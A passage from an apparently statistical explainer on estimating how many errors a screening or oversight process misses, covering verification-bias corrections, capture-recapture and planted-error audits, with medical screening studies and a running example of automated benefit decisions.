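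If the same imbalance occurred in both of the agency's samples, the estimate of missed errors would rise from 160 to about 190 and the estimated capture rate would fall from 56% to 51%. This imbalance could arise if a checker who can't open a file replaces it with one that looks interesting. If checkers instead skip long files to save time, and long files contain more errors, the estimated capture rate will be too high. To avoid both problems, the agency can fix the list of files in advance, forbid substitutions and record every file that nobody managed to check.

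Medical researchers find this harder because patients can refuse. In two large studies of cervical screening, researchers tried to verify a random sample of healthy-looking people.

### Two cervical screening studies

Doctors screen for cervical cancer with two tests. Cytology, the basis of the Pap test, looks for abnormal cells under a microscope. The HPV test looks for the DNA of the human papillomavirus types that cause nearly all cervical cancers. The reference standard is a biopsy taken during colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Pathologists grade precancerous changes from CIN1, the mildest, to CIN3.

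Women with two negative results normally have no colposcopy. But in studies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of HPV tests, researchers typically sent a random 5% or so of these women for colposcopy, according to the FDA's *New Approaches in the Evaluation for High-Risk Human Papillomavirus Nucleic Acid Detection* (2019). They then used the disease rate in that sample to estimate how much disease there was among all the women with two negative results.

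#### ATHENA

ATHENA was such a study, run by the manufacturer Roche. It enrolled 47,208 women at 61 clinics in the United States (Wright, Stoler and colleagues, 2012, *The ATHENA human papillomavirus study*). Every woman with abnormal cytology was invited for colposcopy, as were women aged 25 or older who tested positive on either of two older HPV tests. A computer also picked 1,041 women of that age who were negative on all of these tests, about one in 35, and 895 of them attended. Neither the women nor the doctors examining them knew the test results, except when cytology suggested cancer, so a doctor could not examine a woman less carefully because her tests were negative.

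The analysts applied the Begg–Greenes correction, grouping the women by age, cytology result and HPV result. Among women aged 25 or older who had colposcopy, 5.5% had CIN2 or worse. The corrected estimate for all women in that age group was 1.8%.

The correction changed sensitivity a great deal. *Crude* in the table means calculated from the biopsied women alone.

| Test and target | Crude sensitivity | Adjusted sensitivity |
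|---|---|---|
| **Cytology, for CIN3 or worse** | 53.3% | 42.6% |
| **HPV test in women of 30 or older with normal cytology, for CIN2 or worse** | 83.2% | 34.5% |

The crude cytology figure comes from *Performance of carcinogenic human papillomavirus (HPV) testing and HPV16 or HPV18 genotyping* (2011), and the adjusted one comes from a review, *Is 58% sensitivity for detection of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia 3 and invasive* (2014). The two cytology figures are comparable because the adjusted one also counts every abnormal cytology result as positive, as Davey explains in *CAP Today*. Both HPV figures come from Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST*, a summary of the approval documents. The fall is steeper for the HPV test because the second row includes only women with normal cytology, and doctors examined very few of those who were also HPV-negative.

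In ATHENA, the HPV test had a crude sensitivity of 92.0% for CIN3 or worse. The adjusted sensitivity of 58% in the review's title describes a screening procedure, not the test alone. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2014), women with HPV types 16 or 18 went straight to colposcopy under this procedure, while those with other high-risk types went only if their cytology was also abnormal. The procedure therefore missed some women whom the HPV test had correctly identified, so part of the drop from 92% to 58% is not due to verification bias.

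The adjusted figures depend on very few women. The review attributes the fall in sensitivity to nine cases of CIN3 in women who were negative on both cytology and the new HPV test, from which the analysts extrapolated to roughly 160 undetected cases. That estimate probably rests on only four or five of the nine. Each woman examined in the random sample represented about 36 others, so nine cases would have implied more than 300. The other women must have had colposcopy for another reason, most likely a positive result on one of the older HPV tests. Some of the biopsy readings among test-negative women were also doubtful, as a later section explains.

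#### The Swiss study

*The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional* (Bigras and de Marval, 2005) compared the same two kinds of test in 13,842 women in Switzerland. The target was a high-grade lesion (CIN2 or CIN3).

| HPV test | Cytology | Women | Usable biopsies | Lesions found | Lesions estimated in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative** | **Negative** | 12,508 | 502 | 0 | 0 |
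| **Negative** | **Positive** | 191 | 124 | 2 | 3.1 |
| **Positive** | **Negative** | 841 | 667 | 34 | 42.9 |
| **Positive** | **Positive** | 302 | 240 | 46 | 57.9 |

The adjusted sensitivity was 97.0% for the HPV test and 58.7% for cytology. The unadjusted figures from the biopsied women were almost the same, at 80/82 (97.6%) and 48/82 (58.5%). The correction changed little because none of the 502 double-negative women had high-grade lesions, so the estimated number of missed cases in that group was zero whatever the sampling weight.

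Both studies selected women at random, but some did not attend, so the women examined were not a fully random sample. Bigras and de Marval had to send up to 700 invitations to reach their target of 500 women, and 14% of the double-negative women selected in ATHENA never came. If women who worry about their health or have symptoms are more likely to accept, lesions will be more common among those examined than among all double-negative women. If the women who accept are instead those who attend screening more regularly, lesions will be less common. We can't tell from either study which is the case.

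### When few missed cases turn up

The ATHENA and Swiss results both depend on how many lesions were found in a small sample. In the 500-patient example from Cronin and Vickers, 40 patients with normal images have biopsies. Corrected sensitivity is 57% if those biopsies find five cancers and 100% if they find none. Chance alone could easily produce much of this range. The 95% interval for a rate of 5 in 40 runs from 4% to 27%, so a repeat of the study might well find two cancers instead of five.

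Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. The test's true AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher test result than a randomly chosen person without it, was 0.75. As in real screening, people with higher test results were more likely to be verified. Nothing else affected verification, so the missing-at-random assumption was true.

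With 10% of people verified, the corrected AUC was right on average, but the middle 95% of results ran from 0.58 to 0.86. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a fully verified study of 100 people would have been about as precise. The 95% bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, containing the true value 77% of the time with 10% verified, 89% with 30% and 93% with 60%.

A further comparison shows that the choice of people to verify mattered more than the number verified. When 10% of people were verified, spread fairly evenly over high and low test results, 93% of the intervals contained the true value. When 60% were verified but almost none of them had low results, the design hardly ever found a missed case, and only 67% of the intervals contained the true value.

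The bootstrap fails here, as it did in Day and colleagues' prostate study, because it can only reuse the observed results. If a study finds one missed case, every resample contains either copies of that case or no missed cases, and never the different missed cases that another sample might have found.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a well-known study of PSA screening, which Punglia and colleagues published in 2003. In that study, 705 of the 6,691 men had a biopsy. The corrected AUC for men under 60 was 0.86. The published graphs implied that no biopsy had found cancer in a man under 60 with a PSA below 0.9 nanograms per millilitre. About 2,300 men were in this group, and a single cancer among those biopsied would have lowered the AUC to about 0.78. Cronin and Vickers used data from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which recommended biopsies regardless of PSA, to estimate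 that the group contained well over 100 cancers.

By contrast, a heart scan study with 14,273 patients had 32 verified false negatives and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. That estimate would rise only to 68% with 25 verified false negatives, and fall only to 62% with 40.

When errors are rare, the variance formula implies that the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases, as a share of the estimate, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number found. It is about 40% with 6 found, 18% with 32, and 10% with 100. An agency should therefore plan its sample around the number of errors it expects to find. To measure the capture rate to within 10 percentage points, the agency in the example would need to check about 1,900 unflagged decisions, even if it re-read every upheld one. To measure it to within 5 points, it would need to check about 5,800.

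### When the sample contains no errors at all

A sample without errors gives an estimate of zero missed errors and, by the usual formula, a standard error of zero. Neither is believable, but the analyst can still calculate an exact upper limit. If K of the N negative cases have the condition, the chance that a random sample of m contains none of them is:

C(N − K, m) / C(N, m)

Here C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m cases from N. The upper limit is the largest K for which the chance of a sample without errors is at least 5%.

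Suppose the agency's checkers had found no errors in the 950 unflagged decisions. The largest K would then be 58, so the agency could say with 95% confidence that at most 58 of the 19,000 were wrong. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit for the error rate at 3/m, which is 0.32% here, or 60 decisions. Tang and colleagues use a stricter cut-off of 2.5%, which matches the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval and gives 71.

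If the estimate of 40 upheld errors is right, the capture rate would be at least 200/298, or 67%. The usual formula would give 83%.

The same calculation makes the Swiss study's sensitivity estimates less certain. Finding no lesions in 502 biopsies is compatible with up to 72 high-grade lesions among the 12,508 double-negative women. Adding 72 to the estimated total of 104 would lower the HPV test's sensitivity from 97% to 57%, and cytology's from 59% to 35%. Bigras and de Marval report an interval of 91.8% to 99.4% for the HPV test. Treating the 104 estimated lesions as if biopsies had found them all gives the same interval, which leaves out the uncertainty about the double-negative women, who were 90% of the study.

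Bigras and de Marval mention two other studies, in Costa Rica and China, that found no such lesions in 150 and 1,274 double-negative women. If missed lesions are equally rare in all three countries, pooling all 1,926 biopsies lowers the limit for the Swiss women to about 19 lesions, and the HPV test's sensitivity would be at least 82%. ATHENA reported lesions in double-negative women, which is a reason to doubt that they are equally rare, although its laboratories and pathologists were different.

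Upper limits of this kind need many checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the number of error-free checks required to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below some target ε:

m ≥ log(1/0.05) / log(1/(1 − ε))

A target of 1% requires 299 checks, and a target of 0.1% requires 2,995. To show that fewer than 20 of its 19,000 unflagged decisions were wrong, the agency would need to check about 2,640 of them and find no errors.

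They also prove that a better method would still have to check many unflagged decisions. In the same example, any method that wrongly gives the all-clear at most 5% of the time, and gives it at least 95% of the time when there are no errors, must check at least 855 unflagged decisions on average. This is true even if it chooses each file based on what the previous ones showed, and even if it also checks every flagged decision. A better method could therefore save at most about two thirds of the work.

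### What an oversight body needs to sample

An oversight body has to sample both the upheld decisions and the unflagged ones, because errors can remain in either group. If the agency in the example had sampled only the unflagged decisions, it would have estimated 120 errors there but known nothing about errors among the 760 upheld decisions. Its capture rate could then have been anywhere from 19% to 63%. If it had sampled only the upheld decisions, the range would have been 1% to 83%, because any number of the 19,000 unflagged decisions could have been wrong.

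The Neyman rule also helps divide checks between the two groups. With the error rates in the example, it would assign 112 of the 1,102 checks to upheld decisions and 990 to unflagged ones, close to the 152 and 950 that the agency used. A body that mainly wants to know how well the reviewers perform should check more upheld decisions than this.

Drawing one random sample from all 20,000 decisions would be simpler but less precise. A sample of 1,342 would contain about 24 errors, and reviewers would have overturned about 13 of them. The standard error of the capture rate would be about 10 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for separate samples. The sample would include only 16 overturned decisions, whereas the agency's design checks all 240.

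A low error rate among unflagged decisions is not enough to show that oversight works. In the example, more than 99% of the unflagged decisions were right, but the few that were wrong made up a third of all the errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about rare documents. If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that the relevant documents missed by a filter make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the filter may still have missed half of the relevant documents.

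#### Errors with a common cause

Software errors tend to repeat. A faulty update might miscalculate every rent payment processed on one day and cause 60 of the 120 unflagged errors. A random sample of individual decisions still gives an unbiased estimate, because the formulas depend on how the computer drew the files, not on whether the errors are independent.

A sample of whole days can give a badly wrong estimate, even if it includes as many decisions. Suppose the agency works 250 days a year and checks every unflagged decision from a random 5% of those days. It will usually miss the day with the faulty update and estimate about 60 errors. About one time in twenty, it will include that day and estimate more than 1,200. The estimates are right on average, but no single one is likely to be close. Audits that take all the files from one office, one caseworker or one week have this weakness,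 and the variance formula above doesn't account for it.

When a checker finds an error with a traceable cause, the agency will naturally search for others like it. It should correct all of them, but it can't count them as part of the random sample. Suppose the checkers find six errors in the sample, trace one to a software fault and discover 40 more errors from the same fault. Multiplying all 46 by 20 would give 920 missed errors, which is far too high because only the six sampled errors should be multiplied.

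Adaptive cluster sampling handles this correctly. The search would have uncovered all 41 errors if the sample had included any one of them, and the chance of that was 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%. Together, the 41 errors therefore count as 41/0.88, or about 47. The other five errors, which don't share a cause with any other known error, count as 1/0.05, or 20, each. The estimated total is about 147 unflagged errors. This works only if the search finds every error with the same cause, whichever one it starts from.

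A random sample can completely miss a small group of related errors. A 5% sample has about a 5% chance of including none of 60 related errors, but a 36% chance of including none of 20. If 20 related errors could do serious harm, for example by cutting off payments to one group of disabled applicants, the agency needs to sample more of that group's decisions and give them their own sampling weight.

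#### Keeping the estimate valid over time

A random sample describes only the decisions it was drawn from. If the agency takes its sample in March and a software update introduces a fault in June, the estimate will not include the errors that fault causes. Drawing a few files every week costs no more than one large audit and covers every version of the system.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that an agency may use the errors in its sample to redesign the flag, but can't use the same sample to measure how well the new flag works. The designers have already seen those errors and have probably made sure that the new version catches them. The agency needs a fresh random sample, which its checkers examine only after the new flag is final.

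## What can be estimated without a random sample

An agency that never draws a random sample still re-examines some unflagged and upheld decisions, because an applicant appeals, someone complains or a member of staff notices something odd. An analyst could put the number of errors found this way into the Begg–Greenes correction, but the correction assumes that the re-examined decisions are wrong as often as the others in their group. That assumption probably fails for appeals, because people who appeal usually have a reason to think the decision was wrong.

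### Why appeals are a selective check

When files get a second check only if someone appeals, the results for the other files are missing not at random, because whether people appeal depends partly on whether the decision was wrong.

The bias can go either way. Applicants who were paid too little have a reason to appeal, so their cases are overrepresented among the second checks. The error rate in those checks is then higher than in the remaining decisions, and the correction makes oversight look worse than it is. Applicants who were paid too much have a reason not to appeal, so their cases rarely get a second check, and oversight looks better than it is. De Groot and colleagues similarly point out that the direction and size of the bias depend on how selective the reasons are for not verifying a patient.

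Suppose underpaid applicants are five times as likely to appeal as correctly paid ones, and overpaid applicants never appeal. If half of the wrong decisions are overpayments, a wrong decision is on average 2.5 times as likely to get a second check as a right one. If nine in ten are overpayments, it is half as likely. The agency can't correct for this by stratifying on the direction of the error, because it doesn't know the direction in files that nobody has re-read.

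### Assuming a ratio: Zhou's method

In 1993 Zhou, who later worked with Harel on multiple imputation, extended the Begg–Greenes correction to this situation. The analyst assumes a value for the ratio

k = P(V=1 | T, D=1) / P(V=1 | T, D=0)

For the agency, k is a wrong decision's chance of getting a second check divided by a right decision's chance, within the same group. If k is 5, each right decision among the second checks stands for five times as many decisions as each wrong one. In a group of N decisions, where the second checks found s wrong and r right, the estimate is therefore:

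Wrong decisions = N × s / (s + k × r)

When k = 1, this is the Begg–Greenes correction. Arifin and Yusof explain that the method uses one ratio for positive cases and another for negative ones. Researchers rarely know either ratio, so they try a range of values and report the lowest and highest results.

Suppose the 950 second checks of unflagged decisions in the running example had come from appeals. These checks found 6 wrong decisions and 944 right ones. Suppose also that the random sample of upheld decisions still gave an estimate of 40 errors in that group.

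| k | Estimated wrong among 19,000 unflagged | System capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 239 | 42% |
| **1** | 120 | 56% |
| **2** | 60 | 67% |
| **5** | 24 | 76% |
| **20** | 6 | 81% |

The ratio k can't be much higher than 20, because at 20 the six errors already found would be the only ones. The data give no useful lower limit. If k were 0.0003, nearly all of the 18,050 decisions that nobody re-read would be wrong.

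If the second checks of upheld decisions also came from appeals, the range would be even wider. With the same ratio in both groups, the capture rate would range from 39% at k = 0.5 to 86% at k = 5.

Appeals alone cannot establish which of these values is right. An agency could estimate k by drawing a random sample once and comparing it with that year's appeals. Suppose 950 appeals against unflagged decisions revealed 30 errors, while a random sample suggested that 120 of the 19,000 were wrong. Then k is (30/920) / (120/18,880), or about 5. The agency could use this value in later years with appeals alone, but only while people's reasons for appealing stayed the same, and a simpler appeal form might change them.

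### Estimating the ratio from a model

Kosinski and Barnhart proposed in 2003 to estimate how verification depends on disease instead of assuming it. Their selection model splits the data into three parts:

P(D, T, V | X) = P(D | X) × P(T | X, D) × P(V | X, D, T)

The model consists of three logistic regressions. The first describes how common the disease is among patients with characteristics X, the second how accurate the test is, and the third who gets verified. The third includes disease as a predictor, which allows the results to be missing not at random. Leaving disease out of the third regression brings back the missing-at-random assumption.

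Nobody knows the disease status of the unverified patients, so the program enters each of them twice, once as diseased and once as healthy, with weights that add up to one. It fits the three regressions, uses them to update the weights, and repeats both steps until the results hardly change.

Arifin and Yusof applied the model to the heart scans. Without covariates, it gave a sensitivity of 71%, compared with 82% under the missing-at-random assumption. The model's 95% interval, 62% to 80%, is narrower than the Begg–Greenes interval, which is surprising for a method that assumes less.

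The data can't determine the answer. They consist of six counts with a known total, so only five are free to vary, but the model has six unknowns: the prevalence, the sensitivity, the specificity and three coefficients for verification. Many combinations of these unknowns reproduce the six counts exactly, including the following three.

| Odds of angiography for diseased patients, relative to healthy patients with the same scan result | Sensitivity |
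|---|---|
| **0.29** | 71% |
| **1** | 82% |
| **3** | 88% |

The program can reach different combinations depending on where its search starts, and the published interval does not include this uncertainty. The 71% solution also implies that doctors were much less likely to send diseased patients for angiography than healthy patients with the same scan result, which is hard to believe because the doctors could also see the patients' symptoms.

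Alonzo notes that the method requires covariates or more than one diagnostic test. When Arifin and Yusof added the patients' age group, the estimate was again 71%, but the interval widened to 51% to 89%. The interval for the negative predictive value ran from 9% to 93%. The calculation took 15 hours, and such slow progress is typical when many solutions fit the data almost equally well.

A covariate helps only if the analyst also assumes that some effects are the same at every value of it, for example that disease changes the odds of angiography by the same factor in younger and older patients. Alonzo mentions that researchers can test whether results are missing at random by checking whether the coefficient for disease in the model's third regression is zero. That test relies on the same assumptions about the form of the model, so a reassuring result does not prove that the results are missing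 at random.

An agency that fitted this model to its appeals would face the same difficulty. The software would report a capture rate and an interval, but the agency could not tell from either how much the results depended on the form of the regressions.

### Every value the data allow

Kosinski and Barnhart also proposed a method that avoids such assumptions. In *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), they say that corrections for results missing not at random rest on "ultimately uncheckable assumptions". They therefore calculate every combination of sensitivity and specificity consistent with the data, and call this set the test ignorance region.

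Let u₁ be the number of diseased patients among the unverified positives, and u₀ the number among the unverified negatives. With s₁ and s₀ for the verified patients with disease, as before:

Sensitivity = (s₁ + u₁) / (s₁ + u₁ + s₀ + u₀)

The analyst lets u₁ and u₀ each range from none of the unverified patients to all of them. Sensitivity could then be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100% for the heart scans, and from 10% to 83% for the stress echocardiography study.

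Even regions this wide can rule out some pairs of estimates. In the echocardiography study, Alonzo shows that the uncorrected pair, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%, lies outside the region. The two figures therefore cannot both be right for the whole group, whatever is assumed about the unverified patients.

In the agency's version with appeals, between 6 and 18,056 of the unflagged decisions were wrong, so the capture rate is between 1% and 81%. If nobody checks unflagged decisions, the range is 1% to 83%, as in the earlier case where the agency sampled only upheld decisions. If nobody re-reads the upheld decisions either, the upper end rises to 100%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof means no analysis of the flagged decisions can raise the lower end.

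Extra assumptions can raise the minimum capture rate, but modest ones don't raise it much. The agency could assume that unflagged decisions are wrong no more often than flagged ones, which only requires the flag to be no worse than picking files at random. The error rate among flagged decisions is 24%, so up to 4,560 unflagged decisions could then be wrong, and the capture rate would be at least 4%. Assuming instead that unflagged decisions are wrong no more often than upheld ones would raise the minimum to 16%.

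### Bayesian versions

Bayesian methods replace a range of possible values with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. Alonzo describes a method by Martinez and colleagues (2006) that puts priors on Zhou's ratios as well as on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. They base the priors for sensitivity and specificity on the Begg–Greenes estimates. Calculating those estimates from the same data uses the data twice and pulls the result towards the missing-at-random answer. Buzoianu and Kadane (2008) instead put priors on the coefficients of Kosinski and Barnhart's three regressions.

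When many solutions fit the data equally well, a prior still gives a definite answer, but that answer depends largely on the prior. Suppose the agency believes that k lies between 0.5 and 5, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The capture rate then has a median of 63%, and the middle 95% of values run from 43% to 75%, even before allowing for the small number of errors found. Ten times as many decisions and appeals would not narrow that range.

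Arifin and Yusof mention another Bayesian method, by Hajivandi and colleagues (2018), for studies that verify no negative cases. It needs a prior only for the prevalence of the disease. In oversight, the equivalent is the share of all automated decisions that are wrong. The agency knows that its reviewers correctly overturned 200 decisions, so:

System capture rate = 200 / (20,000 × overall error rate)

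If the overall error rate is 1.5%, the capture rate is 67%. At 2% it is 50%, and at 3% it is 33%. The method is useful if the agency has good evidence about the overall error rate, such as a national audit of similar decisions. Without such evidence, the capture rate is calculated from a guess.

### Comparing two flags

An agency that is choosing between two algorithms may not need to know how many errors either one misses. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* describes the paired screen-positive design, in which every patient has both screening tests but only those who test positive on at least one have the reference standard. If test A finds a of the patients with the disease and test B finds b, then, with M for the unknown total:

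Sensitivity of A / sensitivity of B = (a/M) / (b/M) = a/b

The total cancels, so researchers can work out the ratio without examining anyone who tested negative twice. They can work out the ratio of the two false alarm rates in the same way, using the healthy people who tested positive. Pepe, Alonzo's co-author on the estimators described earlier, compares this with case-control studies, which can show how many times more common a disease is among smokers than among non-smokers, but not how common it is in either group.

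Suppose the agency runs a new flag alongside the old one on the same 20,000 decisions and gives a second check to every decision that either flag selects. Among the wrong decisions, both flags select the same 220, only the new one selects another 80, and only the old one selects another 20.

| | Wrong decisions selected |
|---|---|
| **New flag** | 300 |
| **Old flag** | 240 |
| **Either flag** | 320 |

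The new flag is 300/240, or 1.25, times as sensitive as the old one. The new flag could detect 83% of errors and the old one 67%, or they could detect 25% and 20%. There are at least 320 errors in all, so the old flag's sensitivity is at most 240/320, or 75%, but the data give no useful lower limit.

The ratio and the number of correct decisions that each flag sends to reviewers may be enough to choose between the two flags. The design suits software better than medicine. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* calls it infeasible in its own example, a comparison of two cervical screening tests, but an agency can run two programs on the same files at little cost.

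The ratio can still mislead if both flags miss the same large group of errors. A flag that finds 25% more errors than the other is a real improvement, but the agency might do better to look for a way to find the errors that both miss.

Pepe's method also allows for factors that affect the two tests differently. One application examines whether race affects the relative accuracy of prostate cancer tests, and another whether tumour grade affects the relative accuracy of two cervical tests. An agency could likewise check whether its new flag has the same advantage for all types of case.

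### Two independent reviewers

Two people who read the same files can estimate how many errors they both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the method's use in proofreading to the mathematician George Pólya in 1975. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

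Suppose a text has e errors, and that one proofreader finds each error with probability p and the other with probability q. They find about a = pe and b = qe errors. If they work independently, about c = pqe errors will be on both lists. Therefore:

ab/c = (pe × qe) / (pqe) = e

Klazar proves that when readers are independent and the text contains enough errors, this estimate is almost always within a small percentage of the true number.

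Suppose two reviewers separately read all 1,000 flagged decisions, and the agency confirms the errors they report. The first finds 200, the second finds 180, and 150 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 180 / 150, or 240. Together they found 230 different errors, so about 10 remain. The overlap also gives an estimate of each reviewer's sensitivity. The first found 150 of the second's 180 errors, or 83%.

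This matches the figure in the running example, and no one had to re-examine the decisions that both reviewers upheld. However, the method cannot estimate errors among the unflagged decisions, because neither reviewer read them.

#### When both reviewers miss the same errors

The formula underestimates the total number of errors when the reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose the flagged decisions also contain 60 errors that neither reviewer would recognise, perhaps because their training left out a rule. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 240, but the true total would be 300 and the first reviewer's sensitivity would be 67%.

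Partial blind spots also make the estimate too low. If 240 errors are half easy and half hard, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, each finds 144 errors. Even if the reviewers never influence each other, 108 errors will be on both lists, because both lists consist mainly of easy errors. The estimate is then 192, a fifth below the true number.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows how large the effect can be. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. In one comparison, the model that had written the material reviewed it in a fresh session and found 56 of the errors. A model from another developer found 64, including 35 that the first model had also found.

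Pólya's formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total. The models had found 85 different errors between them and 65 remained, but the formula implies that only about 17 did. For two sessions of the same model, the formula gives fewer than 80 errors, which suggests that a copy of the first reviewer is an even worse choice of second reviewer.

A model may have reported some of the 65 errors. Song used a program to match the reports to the planted errors and did not check its matches by hand. If the program failed to recognise reports of certain errors, whichever model made them, both models would appear to have missed those errors.

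Software engineers had found the same tendency among human inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compares several versions of the method using data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and proposes adjusting them with a factor based on past experience. This improved the estimates, but an organisation can calculate the factor only if it has previously learned the true number of faults.

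#### Using appeals as the second reviewer

An agency might treat the flag as one reviewer and appeals as the other, since both identify wrong decisions from the full 20,000. Suppose the flag selected 240 wrong decisions, appeals revealed 30, and 10 were found by both. The formula gives 240 × 30 / 10, or 720 errors, twice the 360 in the running example.

Here the estimate is too high because the two methods overlap too little. Reviewers corrected 200 of the flagged errors before the applicants saw them, so those applicants had no reason to appeal. The opposite bias is also possible, since a glaring error is likely to be both flagged and appealed. An agency with only these counts can't tell which effect is stronger.

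### Planting known errors

An agency can also test its reviewers by planting known errors in their queue. The reviewers' sensitivity to these errors is the number they catch divided by the number planted.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted appeared above each table, and the participant had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

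Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught just 31% of the errors that could be recognised only by applying the written rules about which figures count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One further table had a correct figure, but seeing why it was correct required knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

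An overall catch rate therefore depends on which errors the agency plants. These participants would catch about 67% of errors if wrong digits, wrong years, wrong categories and broken rules were equally common, but only about 36% if nine in ten errors broke a rule. An agency that plants mostly typing mistakes, because those are easy to invent, will overestimate how well its staff find real errors.

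Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants missed more errors than the others but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, nor did making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect.

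The form and the people both affect the result, so an agency should plant errors in its own staff's real queue, and it must remove them before any payment goes out. A separate exercise in which over half of the files are wrong, as in the last seven tables here, may make reviewers unusually suspicious, although the lack of any effect from the first three figures is some evidence against this.

Planted errors can test AI reviewers too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)* inserted 177 errors into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine-learning papers. The two best systems caught 71% and 61% of the errors in astrophysics, and 77% and 81% of those in machine learning. Two openly available models designed to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% in either field. Without planted errors, someone reading their reviews might not have noticed how many errors they missed.

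#### Why planted errors do not measure the flag

Suppose the agency plants 100 errors in its review queue and reviewers overturn 83 of them. If real flagged errors are equally hard to spot, the 200 real errors that reviewers overturned are about 83% of all the real errors in the queue. The queue therefore contained about 241 real errors, of which reviewers upheld about 41. This agrees with the estimate from the second checks, and the agency didn't have to re-read any upheld decisions. Because of chance alone, the reviewers' sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, which would mean the queue contained between about 225 and 270 real errors.

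But the agency put the planted errors directly into the queue, after the algorithm chooses which decisions to flag. How often reviewers caught the planted errors is no evidence about the 19,000 decisions that never reached the queue, so the capture rate could still be anywhere from 1% to 83%.

The agency could instead plant errors among the incoming decisions before the algorithm processes them, and count how many the algorithm flags. This would measure its sensitivity only to the kinds of errors that staff thought to plant. An algorithm that can't read handwritten tenancy agreements would score well if every planted error were in a typed payslip, and staff who didn't know about the weakness would have no reason to plant errors in handwritten documents.

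## When the second check is wrong or differs between groups

The calculations so far treat the second check as always right and equally thorough in every group. Medical researchers often deliberately use the best examination for patients with a positive result and a cheaper or safer one for patients with a negative result, then combine the findings as if everyone had had the same examination. This practice, called differential verification, leaves no patient unverified, but de Groot and colleagues warn that it biases every measure of accuracy, because the two examinations differ in quality or even in how they define the disease.

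### X-rays for some elbows and telephone calls for others

Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues (2008), in *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture*, studied whether people who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. They tested 1,740 patients at five emergency departments in south-west England. Of the 1,138 patients who could not fully straighten the elbow (a positive result), 521 had a fracture.

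Adults who could straighten the elbow were supposed to go home without an X-ray, while doctors decided which children to X-ray. Patients who weren't X-rayed got a phone call 7 to 10 days later, and came back for an X-ray if they still had pain, stiffness or any other concern. The researchers assumed that the rest had no significant fracture.

The researchers lost touch with four of the 602 patients who tested negative. Of the other 598, 181 had an X-ray at the first visit, so the two checks can be compared.

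| Patients with a negative result | Number | Fractures found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults, X-ray** | 58 | 2 | 3.4% |
| **Adults, telephone call** | 253 | 3 | 1.2% |
| **Children, X-ray** | 123 | 12 | 9.8% |
| **Children, telephone call** | 164 | 0 | 0% |

The published accuracy figures combine all four rows. De Groot and colleagues instead correct for partial verification, treating the patients who had only a telephone call as unverified. The Begg–Greenes correction gives the figures below.

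| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As published** | 96.8% | 48.5% | 97.2% |
| **Corrected** | 91.8% | 47.2% | 92.3% |
| **Corrected, adults and children separately** | 93.1% | 47.5% | 93.5% |

The negative predictive value falls along with sensitivity. Partial verification can leave this value unchanged, but here the weaker check affects the patients used to calculate it. De Groot and colleagues put the desired value at 97% or more, which the estimate narrowly met before the correction but no longer meets.

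The corrected figures may overstate how many fractures were missed among the children. If doctors X-rayed the children whose elbows looked worst, fractures were less common among the other 164. The 58 X-rayed adults are closer to a random sample, since 52 of them were X-rayed only because staff, mostly temporary, misunderstood the protocol or didn't know about it. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, use the adults alone and estimate that the telephone calls missed about six fractures, which would lower the adults' sensitivity from 98.4% to 96.6%. But this estimate is based on only two fractures. Even if the calls had missed none, a random sample of 58 of the 311 adults would have included at least two of the five known fractures about 23% of the time.

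Whether a telephone call is a worse check than an X-ray depends on the question. Only two of the 17 fractures found in patients with a negative result needed a change in treatment. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient will recover without help may learn more from a call after a week than from an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues make the same point about appendicitis, where a microscope reveals inflammation that might have cleared up without surgery.

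An agency can easily create the same problem. Suppose its second check involves phoning applicants and employers about every flagged decision, but only re-reading the file for unflagged ones. If re-reading finds half of the errors that a phone call would, the running example has 240 unflagged errors instead of 120, and the system capture rate is 42% instead of 56%.

### Waiting for cancers to appear

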